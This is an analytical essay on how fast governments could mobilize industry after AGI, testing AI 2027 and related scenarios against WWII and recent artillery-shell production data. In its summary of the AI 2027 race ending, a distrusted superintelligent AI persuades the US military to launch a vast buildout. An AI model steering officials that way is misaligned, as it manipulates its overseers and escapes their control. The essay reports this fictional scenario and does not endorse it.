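# How Fast Could Governments Mobilize Industry After AGI? Scenario Assumptions and the Historical Record

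## What AGI scenarios assume governments will do

In an industrial mobilization, a state redirects the country's factories, labor and materials to a goal it sets, usually war. The usual example is the United States in the 1940s, when car makers switched to building aircraft and tanks. Since 2024, several writers on artificial intelligence have described a similar mobilization in the future. In their scenarios, AI reaches or passes human ability in the late 2020s, and the US and Chinese governments conclude that national power depends on it. The governments then waive permits, set up special economic zones (areas with lighter rules to attract or speed investment) and steer industry much as they would in wartime. Mass production follows about a year later.

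Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Getting from AGI to superintelligence could take months or decades, and much of the disagreement about AI comes from different views of how long it will take.

A state that wants a new product in quantity can refit existing factories (conversion) or build new ones on unused sites (greenfield plants). Conversion uses a building, a power supply and a workforce that are already in place. Builders of a greenfield plant must provide all three, and they usually need permits before they can break ground.

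### From announced AGI to a million robots a month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of such a mobilization. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The month-by-month scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, and splits into two endings in late 2027. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI that its safety team distrusts, and in the "slowdown" ending, it goes back to weaker models that humans can monitor.

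China acts first, a year before anyone announces AGI. In mid-2026 its leader begins to nationalize AI research and creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a very large data center for DeepCent and secure offices and homes for its researchers. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go there. By August 2027 the zone holds 60% of the country's AI computing capacity, equivalent to five million Nvidia H100 chips, and draws 4 gigawatts. The zone has little in common with those that come later in the story, because it manufactures nothing and instead concentrates computers at a site that already has power.

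In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain announces in July 2027 that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheap version of its model to the public. The next month, the White House draws up a contingency plan in case America's lead is threatened. The government could use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to take the data centers of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing capacity from 20% to 50%. The plan covers computers but not factories. Superintelligence arrives four months later, in December 2027.

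In the race ending of AI 2027, the factory buildout begins in mid-2028. OpenBrain's superintelligent system has convinced the US military that China is building new weapons with AI, and Chinese systems make the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both countries create networks of special economic zones, where an AI plans production centrally and the usual "red tape" no longer applies. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs come for the high pay, and the AI guides them through every detail of factory construction using smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The zones produce some consumer goods and weapons, but most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028, they are producing a million new robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a fully self-sufficient zone economy would double in about a year, and that trade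 with the ordinary economy would make it double faster.

In AI 2027, governments create special economic zones about a year after OpenBrain's announcement and about half a year after superintelligence, not within weeks of AGI. Industry then expands quickly, producing a million robots a month only about six months after the chapter opens in mid-2028. That interval is approximate because AI 2027 gives no date for the decision to create the zones.

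In the slowdown ending, by contrast, the president uses the DPA in November 2027, in effect closing the AGI projects of the five leading competitors and selling most of their computing capacity to OpenBrain. According to a footnote to the August plan, this "would be a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted. The slowdown ending avoids that problem by having them agree. They file no lawsuits and accept token payments, and in return they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure.

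Both governments then announce their special economic zones in February 2028, two months before superintelligence, and the zones are running by May. AI research slows down in this ending, but industry mobilizes sooner than it does in the race ending.

This ending also contains the only worked estimate of robot output. American plants build about a million cars a month. AI 2027 estimates that if OpenBrain bought a tenth of those plants and converted them, it might make 100,000 robots a month. The company is by then worth $10 trillion and can pay with a fraction of a percent of its shares. AI 2027 projects that total output of humanoid robots, autonomous vehicles and specialized factory equipment will reach a million units a month by the middle of the year.

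At one robot per car, converting a tenth of the car plants would produce only a tenth of the million robots, and reaching the full million would take the entire American car industry. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say how much of the difference comes from converting more plants, building new ones or making robots that take less work to build than a car.

The two endings of *AI 2027* compare as follows.

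| Step | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain announces AGI | July 2027 | July 2027 |
| Defense Production Act | Contingency plan, August 2027 | Same plan; president uses the act in November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| US and Chinese special economic zones | In the chapter set in mid-2028 | Announcement in February 2028, running by May |
| A million robots a month | End of 2028 | Projection for mid-2028 |

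### The analogy with the Second World War

An appendix gives the reasoning behind these dates. During the Second World War, the United States and other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks, redirected raw materials from consumer to military goods, and rerouted transport to match. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine the same process under superintelligent management. In their scenario, converted factories mass-produce robots, which help build better factories, which then produce more advanced robots. The cycle continues until the zones' economy is as large as the human one and has to find its own raw materials and energy. The wider argument that such a loop would make physical output grow ever faster is called the industrial explosion.

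The scenario has industrial conversion going "about 5x faster" than it did historically. It describes this as a reasonable but very uncertain guess for what a million superintelligences could do together, allowing for bottlenecks. The speedup comes from close supervision, with some AI systems staying on the phone to every supplier and tracking every part, while others watch each worker through a camera and explain which piece to install where. As present-day evidence, the scenario cites a remark by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centers in about a tenth of the normal time. It discounts this remark heavily, and would otherwise forecast much faster growth.

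The fivefold figure is hard to assess because it is unclear which interval is being divided by five. The three months from the announcement of the zones to working factories would imply about 15 months in the 1940s. The four or five months from the announcement to a million robots a month would imply about two years, and the six months in the race ending would imply two and a half years. Each of these durations can be checked against the historical record.

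Wartime conversion is also only a partial precedent, because it used plants, suppliers and workers that already existed. Zones that keep doubling will run out of car factories to convert and must then depend on greenfield plants, about which wartime conversion provides little evidence. The governments of the 1940s were also fighting a war or expected to, whereas in both endings the United States and China arm against each other without open war.

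The authors base the doubling time on a separate comparison with car plants, which they estimate can produce their own weight in vehicles in under a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant, for example, makes about 750,000 two-ton vehicles a year, or 1.5 million tons, and they estimate that the plant weighs well under a million tons. They suggest that a fully robotic economy could therefore perhaps reproduce itself in under a year. The comparison is loose because a car plant does not make car plants, and its weight excludes the mines, steelworks and power stations that supply it.

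### Data centers first, and a slower road

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had argued for a mobilization ten months earlier in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). His mobilization starts before AGI and expands computing capacity and electricity supply, whereas the later scenario's produces robots. Aschenbrenner extrapolates the growth of AI training clusters, the groups of linked chips on which companies develop their models, and projects a single cluster around 2030 that would cost more than $1 trillion and need about 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of current US electricity production. In his scenario, companies pay for most of the early buildout from AI revenue, and the government becomes involved later. He expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, in which the core researchers move to a secure site and Congress funds chips and power on a vast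 scale.

He thinks the obstacles to building all this in the United States are self-made, because permitting, utility regulation and environmental review stretch projects from a few years to a decade or more and push companies toward sites in the Middle East. He proposes building quickly with natural gas or, failing that, deregulating broadly enough to allow very large solar, battery and nuclear projects. In his view, national security should come before both slow procedure and climate commitments. This is advice as much as forecast, and the claim that a government should clear permits for a strategic purpose is weak evidence that it will. The essay is urgent partly because Washington had not done so when it was written.

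A third account, Romeo Dean's *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), includes almost no emergency mobilization. AI improves more slowly, and industrial strength accumulates over years of ordinary competition. Dean, who had earlier co-written *AI 2027* with four others, wrote this piece in three days and says it is not very well researched, but he also calls it a very central story of what he expects.

In Dean's scenario, the US government mostly leaves AI companies alone, cutting red tape for them piecemeal and creating no special economic zones. Power and skilled construction labor run short, solar panels imported from China are expensive, and gas turbine makers, who plan two to three years ahead, keep underestimating demand. In 2028, American AI companies build more computing capacity abroad than at home. China triples its subsidies for the domestic chip supply chain, from about $40 billion a year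 in 2025 to $120 billion, or 3% of the national budget, and invests heavily in electricity and robots. By 2032, China has 200 million robots, compared with 40 million in the United States, and makes them at a fifth of the US cost.

The scenario then splits into two branches. In the fast branch, an American company reaches superintelligence in 2033 while its government knows little about what is happening, and no government makes a decision about industry. In the slow branch, China doubles its output of AI chips every year from 2031 to 2034, while the Western supply chain's output grows 1.6x a year. China takes the lead in AI largely because it can outproduce its rival, and it reaches superintelligence in mid-2035. By then China and the United States are already sabotaging each other. China's leaders give the new system control of nearly a billion robots, and the robot economy begins to double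 every month.

On the slow branch, the industrial base already exists when the state makes its decision. Chinese factories make 100 million robots a year in 2032, with neither AGI nor a wartime decree. This is a strong assumption, because China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the number would have to slightly more than double every year for eight years. But if something like it held, a short interval between decision and output in 2035 would be due more to the earlier buildout than to the speed of the decree.

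Some of these assumptions have changed since publication. A July 2025 note in *AI 2027* postpones by a year and a half the median date for an AI that can do all the coding work of an AI company's best engineer. According to another note, from November 2025, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for AGI when they published, and their medians were somewhat later. Dean now thinks China will take longer to master advanced chipmaking equipment than it does in his story, and estimates that China leads in robots by a factor of four to ten. These revisions change when powerful AI arrives, or the relative strength of the two countries at that point, but not the assumed fivefold acceleration of factory conversion.

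### Five claims inside the assumption

A later date for AGI would delay the whole sequence without making it more or less plausible. The sequence's plausibility depends on five claims, each of which can be false even if the ones before it are true.

1. Leaders agree. Within about a year of announced AGI, those in power in Washington and Beijing decide to put industry on something like a war footing. In the race ending a superintelligent adviser talks them into it. In the slowdown ending an American president chooses it in an election year, with OpenBrain's net approval at around −20%.

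2. The law permits it. Governments already hold the powers to take over computing capacity, suspend reviews and direct suppliers, or they can get them quickly and keep them through a court challenge. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat this as a serious obstacle to the seizure of data centers and resolve it by consent. For the zones they name no statute and describe no lawsuit.

3. Sites open. A zone that exists on paper acquires land, power, roads and buildings. The slowdown ending allows three months for this, and it includes the fitting out of the first factories.

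4. Factories run. Converted plants deliver a product that nobody has mass-produced before, in quantity and to a usable standard. A first unit does not settle this claim, because a plant can finish one machine long before it can finish thousands a month.

5. Output multiplies. Production rises tenfold, from the 100,000 robots a month that converted car plants might yield to a million, and then the whole zone economy doubles every year. Conversion can supply the early part of that rise. The rest needs greenfield plants, and machines and materials to fill them, at a rate that itself keeps doubling.

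## How the speed of mobilization is measured

The measured length of a mobilization depends on which events mark its start and end. The start may be the first vote of funding or the declaration of war, and the end may be the first tank produced or the month of highest output. These choices can change the result by years, even when historians agree on every date. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, robot production reaches a million a month about six months after the special economic zones first appear, but 17 months after the announcement of AGI.

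### Lags and where they begin

The decision-to-output lag is the time from a government's decision to the first deliveries in quantity. The lag to peak runs from the same decision to the highest rate of output. Neither includes the time leaders take to decide, so a country that hesitates for two years and then builds quickly counts as a fast mobilizer.

Between the world wars, American planners expected mobilization to begin on a single day. It did not happen that way. Cancian, Saxton and colleagues (2020), in *Industrial Mobilization*, describe a buildup in three stages, from naval expansion in the mid-1930s to the conversion of civilian factories after Pearl Harbor. They find that US forces were not fully equipped until late 1943 or early 1944. With December 1943 as the end point, the elapsed time depends on the start:

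| Start | Event | Time to December 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| January 1938 | Roosevelt asks Congress for more aircraft and a larger naval program | 5 years 11 months |
| September 1939 | War begins in Europe | 4 years 3 months |
| May 1940 | Roosevelt asks for $896 million and capacity for 50,000 aircraft a year | 3 years 7 months |
| July 1940 | First contract for a new government-owned, privately run plant | 3 years 5 months |
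| December 1941 | The United States enters the war | 2 years |

Analysts disagree on when US mobilization for World War II began. CSBA, a Washington think tank, begins its "Defense Period" in September 1939, while Cancian and colleagues begin their expansion stage in May 1940. Counting from Pearl Harbor makes mobilization look fastest, but it leaves out the previous 19 months, when the government was already ordering weapons and paying for new plants. May 1940 is a better starting point for judging how fast a government could mobilize without such preparations. Even then, American aircraft makers had a head start because large French and British orders since 1938 had given them a reason to expand.

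The choice of end date can distort a measure of mobilization speed as much as the choice of start date. The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, and its factories had finished 64 tanks by the armistice 19 months later. By the end of March 1919, less than five months after the armistice, the total was 799. Measuring only to the armistice would make the tank program look like a failure, when its production line was just beginning to work. For artillery in the same war, Cancian and colleagues put the usual interval from first order to quantity production at 12 to 18 months.

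Lag to peak can also mislead because the peak may reflect demand rather than industry's capacity. If a war ends early, the government cancels orders, or the target is modest, output peaks early and the lag looks short. Nor does the measure apply to an economy that keeps doubling, like those of the zones in *AI 2027*, because it has no peak until something stops its growth.

Military logisticians measure the time from D-day, when fighting begins, to P-day, when production of an item equals wartime consumption (Scott 1970, *The D to P Concept*). Until P-day, stockpiles must cover the shortfall. Suppose an army uses 30 missiles a month, and its suppliers deliver none in the first year and then raise output steadily to 30 a month over the second year. The army needs 360 missiles in stock for the first year and 180 for the second.

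Scott also distinguishes production bases by their condition on D-day: already running at the wartime rate, running slowly, idle but maintained, or not yet built or converted. Bases not yet built or converted need the largest stockpile because they take longest to reach P-day. A mass robot industry created after AGI would mostly start in this condition. P-day is a poor measure of an industry's absolute size, because it can come early in a small war with low consumption, without much new production.

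### Money, capacity and deliveries

War share is military spending as a percentage of national output. American defense spending was about 1 to 1.5% of national output in most of the 1930s, so much of the economy could still be redirected to war. But war share includes soldiers' pay as well as weapons, and it can rise because the rest of the economy shrinks. If national output falls from 100 to 80 while military spending stays at 20, war share rises from 20% to 25%. War share would also exclude the private money that funds the special economic zones in *AI 2027*.

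Spending can precede deliveries by years, and sometimes the deliveries never come. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) describes an example from the recent American effort to make more 155 mm artillery shells, quoting at length from a report by the Pentagon's inspector general. The Army ordered a new metal-parts line in Mesquite, Texas, in November 2022 and planned for it to make 30,000 shell bodies a month. The plant opened in May 2024. By March 2026, the Army had spent close to $500 million on it, and the plant had not made any parts to specification.

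The opening ceremony came 18 months after the order, which is a respectable time for a new factory, but an opening doesn't count as output. The contractor had bought equipment designed for an older shell and tried to adapt it, because the Army expected that to be faster than buying new equipment. Officials knew the process was unproven.

Installed capacity is the amount a plant could make if everything worked, and delivered units are what the customer has accepted. The U.S. Army's *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production* puts the capacity of a plant in Camden, Arkansas, at 50,000 shells a month "when fully operational". Another plant, in Parsons, Kansas, should add 12,000 at full capacity, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*. At full capacity, the two plants would together make 62,000 a month, but the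 whole country was producing 36,000 a month in March 2026. The goal had been 100,000 a month by October 2025.

Capacity figures for different stages of production cannot be added together. One factory forges the shell body and another fills it with explosive, so the slower stage sets the output. The Army expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but it expects the three metal-parts plants other than Mesquite to reach only 71,000 a month by September 2026, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Until more metal-parts capacity exists, about half of the packing capacity would go unused.

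The Pentagon publishes three production rates for many of its weapons. The lowest keeps a line open at reasonable cost, the "1-8-5" rate assumes one eight-hour shift five days a week, and the maximum is what existing tooling allows. Tooling and floor space often run out before a move from one shift to three can triple output. For the Apache attack helicopter, the one-shift rate is 98 a year and the maximum is 144, or 47% more.

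Cancian and colleagues use these rates to estimate how long industry would take to replace the whole Apache fleet of 639. They allow a year to reach the higher rate, during which the plant still makes 98, and then divide the remaining 541 by 144. This gives a total of about 4.8 years, compared with 6.5 at the one-shift rate. Across 38 major programs, the average replacement time falls from 13.8 years to 8.4. Cancian and colleagues also found many errors in the published rates. One satellite program had entered annual figures as monthly ones, which implied a capacity of 48 large satellites a year instead of four.

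### Growth multipliers and doubling times

The growth multiplier is this year's output divided by last year's. If output multiplies by *m* every year, it has multiplied by *m* to the power *t* after *t* years, and it has doubled when that figure equals 2. Solving for *t* and converting to months gives:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(*m*)

If output multiplies by 2.8 each year, it doubles in about 8 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 2.8). At 1.7x a year it doubles in about 16 months, and at 1.0x it never doubles.

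Multipliers tend to be highest when an industry is small, so a falling multiplier can make mobilization seem to be slowing even when output is rising by more each year. American factories made 331 tanks in 1940 and 4,052 in 1941, a multiplier of 12. Output reached 29,497 in 1943, according to a table in Cancian and colleagues' study (their text gives that number for 1944). If the table's date is right, the multiplier averaged about 2.7 a year from 1941 to 1943, but annual output rose by an average of about 12,700 tanks a year, more than three times the increase in 1941.

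Humanoid robots are still made in small numbers, which makes their growth rate look impressive. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that output is doubling every six months. They warn against extrapolating this rate, because growing from hundreds to thousands is easier than growing from hundreds of thousands to a million, and because most buyers today want humanoids for research or marketing. Even if output kept doubling every six months, it would take almost five years to go from 16,000 a year to a million a month.

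The measured speed also depends on the years chosen. American shell output was 14,500 a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that output reached 40,000 a month around the summer of 2024 and then stayed there for nearly a year. From the invasion to the summer of 2024, output grew about 1.5x a year, which is a doubling time of under two years. If the period is extended to March 2026, when output was 36,000 a month, growth falls to about 1.25x a year and the doubling time rises to about three years.

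### Epoch's comparison of demand shocks

Denain and Rivière looked for cases in which a sudden outside shock forced producers of complex physical goods to expand quickly, and compared annual growth before and after the shock. Their multipliers are below, with the doubling times calculated from the formula. FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot flies using a live video feed.

| Case | Before | After | After ÷ before | Doubling time, before → after |
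|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 | 37 → 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 | 9 → 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 | 30 → 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.7 | none → 5 months |
| World FPV drones, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 | 80 → 30 months |
| US and EU shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.7 | none → 16 months |

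Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a shock raises the annual multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. That range excludes rubber, which is above it, and drones, which are below it. Rubber started from almost nothing, and despite its very high multiplier the industry took four years to build. The drone row shows growth of 1.32x, which is hard to reconcile with the same report's description of FPV makers going from small workshops to more than 2 million drones a year. The report gives a similar growth rate for drones of all kinds, so the row may cover a wider category than its label indicates.

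The selection of cases probably favors speed. A shock that industry failed to respond to would not count as a rapid expansion, and four of the six cases come from a single war. The "before" column also depends on the assumed start date of the shock. American tank output was already growing 2.57x a year in the baseline, so rearmament had probably begun by then, and an earlier start date would make the effect of the shock look larger.

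Dividing one growth multiplier by another can also hide large differences. The ratio is 1.7 for both American tanks and modern shells, but tank production's already short doubling time fell by a third, while shell production went from no growth to doubling every 16 months. Claimed speedups can be ambiguous too. If AI made the wartime fighter industry "five times faster", output would grow 14x a year if that meant raising the multiplier fivefold, but about 170x a year if it meant cutting the doubling time to a fifth.

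Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether their cases are optimistic or pessimistic for robots. Demand for a machine that can replace most manual labor could exceed demand for anything in the table, but wartime governments had the power to order whole industries to change what they made. The estimates assume human managers and mostly leave out robots that build robots.

With those assumptions and a shock at the end of 2027, the historical factors imply production of 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, or roughly 0.8 to 2.5 million a month. The separate estimates based on factories and components are lower. At the historical rates, production could reach the million robots a month in *AI 2027* about three years after the shock. To reach it in one year, AI management or robot labor would have to provide most of the extra speed.

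### A template for comparing cases

Mobilizations can be compared using four entries, each with a date or a unit. Delivered goods take precedence over planned capacity. The entries for the American shell program are as follows.

| Entry | What to record | US 155 mm shells |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The act that committed money or legal authority, with its date; any earlier shock or later declaration of war goes beside it | Order for the Mesquite plant, November 2022, nine months after the invasion of Ukraine |
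| First output | First accepted deliveries in quantity, and whether they came from existing, converted or greenfield plants | Existing plants were already delivering; no acceptable parts from Mesquite by March 2026 |
| Peak | Highest sustained rate, and whether supply or demand ended the rise | 40,000 a month from about summer 2024, the highest so far; metal parts are the limit |
| Multiplier | Average annual growth, with the starting quantity and the years covered | About 1.25x a year from 14,500 a month, February 2022 to March 2026 |

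## The United States, 1940 to 1944

American munitions output peaked in November 1943, three and a half years after President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year and less than two years after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor brought the country into the war. The United States did much of the groundwork in the 19 months between Roosevelt's request and the attack.

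### Money and factories before Pearl Harbor

Roosevelt had been trying to enlarge the aircraft industry since 1938. In November of that year his staff proposed an air corps of up to 7,000 planes, and he raised the figure to 10,000. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history of the Army's air arm, he seems mainly to have wanted an industry big enough to supply France and Britain. A later chapter records that foreign orders had taken up a substantial part of American capacity by mid-1940.

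The request of May 1940 therefore went to an industry that was already expanding. It was still for eight times as many military aircraft as American factories would make that year, and according to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945), people considered it far-fetched. The historian Alan Gropman writes in *Industrial Mobilization* (a different work from the study of the same title by Cancian and colleagues) that nobody told the officials in charge which kinds of planes the president wanted.

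Many manufacturers were reluctant to build munitions plants because they had suffered from the boom and bust of the First World War and did not want to own empty factories again. In 1940 Congress let companies deduct the cost of a new munitions plant from their taxable profits over five years. A company with a $10 million plant that would normally last 20 years could then deduct $2 million a year instead of $500,000. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal body created the same year, took on more of the risk by paying for plants and leasing them to the companies that ran them. If the emergency ended early, the government would be left with the buildings.

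According to Gropman, the government paid for a quarter of industrial construction in 1940, two-thirds in 1941 and 92% in 1942. Factory building slowed after the third quarter of 1942, more than a year before munitions output peaked. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the air force history, attributes the success of the aircraft program largely to the capacity that industry added in 1940 and 1941.

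### Six agencies in four years

The government was slower to organize itself than to build. The War and Navy Departments had a plan for a single administrator with power over the whole economy. Roosevelt shelved it in 1939, partly because labor and farm leaders opposed it and critics thought it would draw the country into war. He then created a series of bodies, most of them too weak for the task.

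| Start | Body | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| August 1939 | War Resources Board | Advisory; Roosevelt dissolved it in November |
| May 1940 | Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense | Seven advisers with no chairman and no power to give orders |
| January 1941 | Office of Production Management | Could set some priorities but did not control civilian production |
| August 1941 | Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | Could allocate materials, but departments appealed its decisions to the president |
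| January 1942 | War Production Board | Broad powers over industry, but it left purchasing to the Army and Navy |
| May 1943 | Office of War Mobilization | Could settle disputes among all the other agencies |

The Office of War Mobilization began with a staff of ten, while the War Production Board had 20,000. It could be small because its director, James Byrnes, had Roosevelt's full support and mostly ruled on disputes between other agencies. Gropman argues that output would have been higher if such an authority had existed earlier. That is plausible, but production could evidently grow very fast under a muddled administration. Aircraft factories had already reached a rate of 65,000 planes a year in December 1942, five months before the office opened.

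The early agencies disagreed about civilian car production, among other things. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who ran the price-control agency, ordered car makers to cut future output because they were using steel and other materials that the weapons program needed. The Office of Production Management objected. Industrialists ran much of the office, and many of them wanted to keep selling to civilians. Yet the first task of its aircraft division was to bring car makers into aircraft work, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Roosevelt transferred Henderson's authority over civilian supply to the Office of Production Management.

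Car companies began cutting car output late in 1941 and built the last civilian car on February 10, 1942, nine weeks after Pearl Harbor and 21 months after the call for 50,000 planes. During the war, they made more than half of the country's aircraft engines, about 80% of its tanks and tank parts, and all of the Army's trucks. Even so, they accounted for only about a fifth of munitions output.

### The feasibility dispute

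After Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt set goals that industry could not meet all at once. *Production Miracles* gives them as 45,000 tanks and 800 merchant ships in 1942, and 75,000 tanks and 1,500 ships in 1943. The armed services added large programs of their own. *Regulating the Flow of Materials*, a chapter of an official history of the home front, dates the economy's loss of spare capacity to the period between the spring and fall of 1942.

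Two economists at the War Production Board, Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan, tested whether the goals were possible. Kuznets headed program analysis for the board's planning committee, according to the committee's minutes. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) describes their method, which was based on gross national product and the size of the labor force. National product measures everything an economy makes in a year. An analyst can estimate how large it would be if nearly everyone had a job, subtract what civilians need to live and what industry needs to keep running, and treat the rest as the limit on war output. Kuznets and Nathan found that the military's combined goals exceeded that limit.

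Production goals above what industry can meet do more harm than a simple shortfall because they waste materials. Suppose the Army orders 100 tanks, and industry has the materials for 100 hulls but only 60 engines. The Army gets 60 tanks, and the steel in the 40 useless hulls could have gone into ships. HistoryNet gives aircraft without spark plugs as an example of what the planners feared.

The economists sent their findings to the main planners in September 1942. General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, was furious. Admiral Robinson, the Navy's head of procurement, and Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, sided with Somervell, while the statistician Stacy May sided with Kuznets and Nathan. According to the Hoover Institution's review of historian Jim Lacey's book on the dispute, the underlying question was whether production could support an invasion in 1943.

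According to HistoryNet, the fight lasted two weeks. The military accepted that its goals should not far exceed estimated maximum production, and Donald Nelson, the chairman of the War Production Board, agreed to give the services a role in a new system for allocating metals.

Industry made 24,997 tanks in 1942, or 56% of the original goal, and 29,497 in 1943, or 39%. Shipyards finished about 160 merchant ships a month in the second half of 1943, more than the 125 a month needed to meet that year's goal. Planners revised programs as the war went on, so the missed tank goals do not measure what industry could have done if tanks had been the top priority.

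### Allocating metal

Until then, officials had mostly relied on priority ratings, which determined whose order a supplier filled first. Ratings stop working when too many orders carry the highest one, because they don't limit how much metal customers can claim in total. Officials also didn't know how much metal they needed. The Army and Navy Munitions Board had estimated that a force of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of war, but the real figure was nearly a million tons.

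The new system, the Controlled Materials Plan, covered steel, copper and aluminum. Subcontractors listed the metal they needed for one unit of each product. They sent the lists to the main contractors, who added their own needs and reported the total to the agency buying the weapon. Every quarter the War Production Board compared all the agencies' requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a share. The agencies divided their shares among the main contractors, who passed part of theirs to subcontractors. An agency that wanted aluminum for more bombers than its share allowed had to give up something else.

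Nelson's board announced the plan in November 1942, started it in the second quarter of 1943 and had it fully working in the third. That was too late to explain the growth of 1941 and 1942. The plan probably helped in 1943, when the air force reported that aluminum shortages no longer limited aircraft production except in isolated cases. New smelters also did much to ease the shortage. In 1938 the country had one producer of primary aluminum, with an annual capacity of 300 million pounds, and the wartime program raised output to 2.3 billion.

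### Output and the war share

In the yearly figures below, aircraft numbers and airframe weights come from *The Production Record*, the air force history's chapter on output, and tank numbers come from WW2 Weapons' *U.S. arms production*. The last column is a series by the economic historian Mark Harrison, which Gropman reproduces. Airframe weight, which excludes engines and equipment, is a better measure of output than the number of planes because a heavy bomber takes far more work to build than a trainer.

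| Year | Military aircraft | Airframe weight, million pounds | Tanks | Combat munitions, $ billion at 1944 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | – | – | 0.3 (average, 1935 to 1939) |
| 1940 | 6,086 | 25 | 331 | 1.5 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 90 | 4,052 | 4.5 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 315 | 24,997 | 20 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 759 | 29,497 | 38 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1,101 | 17,565 | 42 |

Gropman also says tank production peaked in 1943, which settles the conflict between the text and the table in Cancian and colleagues' study. But his figure for 1940 is 3,309 tanks, ten times the usual one.

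Merchant shipyards finished 208 vessels in December 1943, totaling just over two million deadweight tons. Counts of all "ships" are much higher but less useful. Gropman gives 40,265 for 1944 and the War Production Board gives 30,889, but most of these must have been landing craft.

The share of national output devoted to the war rose from under 2% in 1939 to about 40% in 1944. Munitions alone came to $61.3 billion in 1944, or 31% of a national product of $199 billion. Higgs, in *Wartime Prosperity*, warns against relying on such figures, arguing that the United States had a command economy during the war, which makes some of the standard statistics for 1942 to 1946 inaccurate and others inappropriate. When the state fixes prices and buys much of the output, the price of a tank is a poor guide to its value compared with a loaf of bread, a problem that counts of planes and tanks avoid.

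Total munitions output peaked in November 1943, but aircraft production did not peak until March 1944, when factories built 9,113 planes. Monthly munitions output stayed above $5 billion from the summer of 1943 through the end of 1944, so total output was higher in 1944 than in 1943.

By 1944, demand limited the output of many products. The War Production Board described 1944 as the first year in which it had largely solved the shortages of materials and factories, and several military programs were level or falling. Industry made 17,565 tanks that year and could presumably have made more if the services had wanted them.

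Gropman rejects the idea that American war production was a miracle. Industrial output rose 45% between 1941 and 1944, not much more than the 38% rise in the peacetime boom between 1921 and 1924. Production of combat munitions grew more than ninefold over the same wartime years because the government moved workers, metal and factories out of other uses. A country can make that shift only once, so the American record gives no example of the repeated doubling in *AI 2027*.

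### Three plants

The Detroit tank arsenal was the quickest of the famous plants to start. In mid-1940 the government asked K. T. Keller, the president of Chrysler, whether the company could make tanks. Keller said yes, then asked where he could see one, according to Michiganology's *Arsenal of Democracy*. In August the Army agreed to build a plant on a new site outside Detroit for Chrysler to run. The layout called for more than 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special jigs and fixtures. Before production began, the Army decided the tank it had ordered was obsolete, so engineers had to design another while the plant was being built.

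Chrysler delivered the first tank on April 24, 1941, eight months after the agreement, but took between one and two years to deliver tanks in quantity. It delivered the 2,000th a year after the first, an average of about 170 a month, and switched the plant to a newer model in July 1942. National tank output peaked in 1943.

Ford took a bigger risk at its plant in Willow Run, Michigan, where it meant to build the B-24, a four-engine bomber, on a full assembly line from the start. It did not have to design the aircraft, because Consolidated, an established aircraft company, had begun work on the B-24 in September 1938 and flown a prototype in December 1939. Willow Run opened in 1942, and by June of that year the air force had accepted 500 B-24s. Ford still got into production later than most aircraft makers. It had trouble adapting car-making methods to airframes and needed more help from the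 aircraft industry than it had expected.

Once Willow Run reached full production, it outproduced every other aircraft plant in the country. It made 92.6 million pounds of airframes in 1944, more than half as much as all of Germany. Ford produced three-quarters of its total airframe weight for 1940 to 1944 in that one year. A scenario that uses Willow Run as a model for mobilization after AGI should therefore allow four years to reach full production, the time from Roosevelt's request to 1944.

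Mass production of aircraft required a fixed design, but pilots in different theaters kept asking for more armor, guns or fuel. The air force therefore sent new planes to be modified at special centers, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Spare parts were also in short supply, because both the White House and the manufacturers wanted a high count of finished planes. By the summer of 1941, the Air Corps was using about a fifth of its new planes for spare parts.

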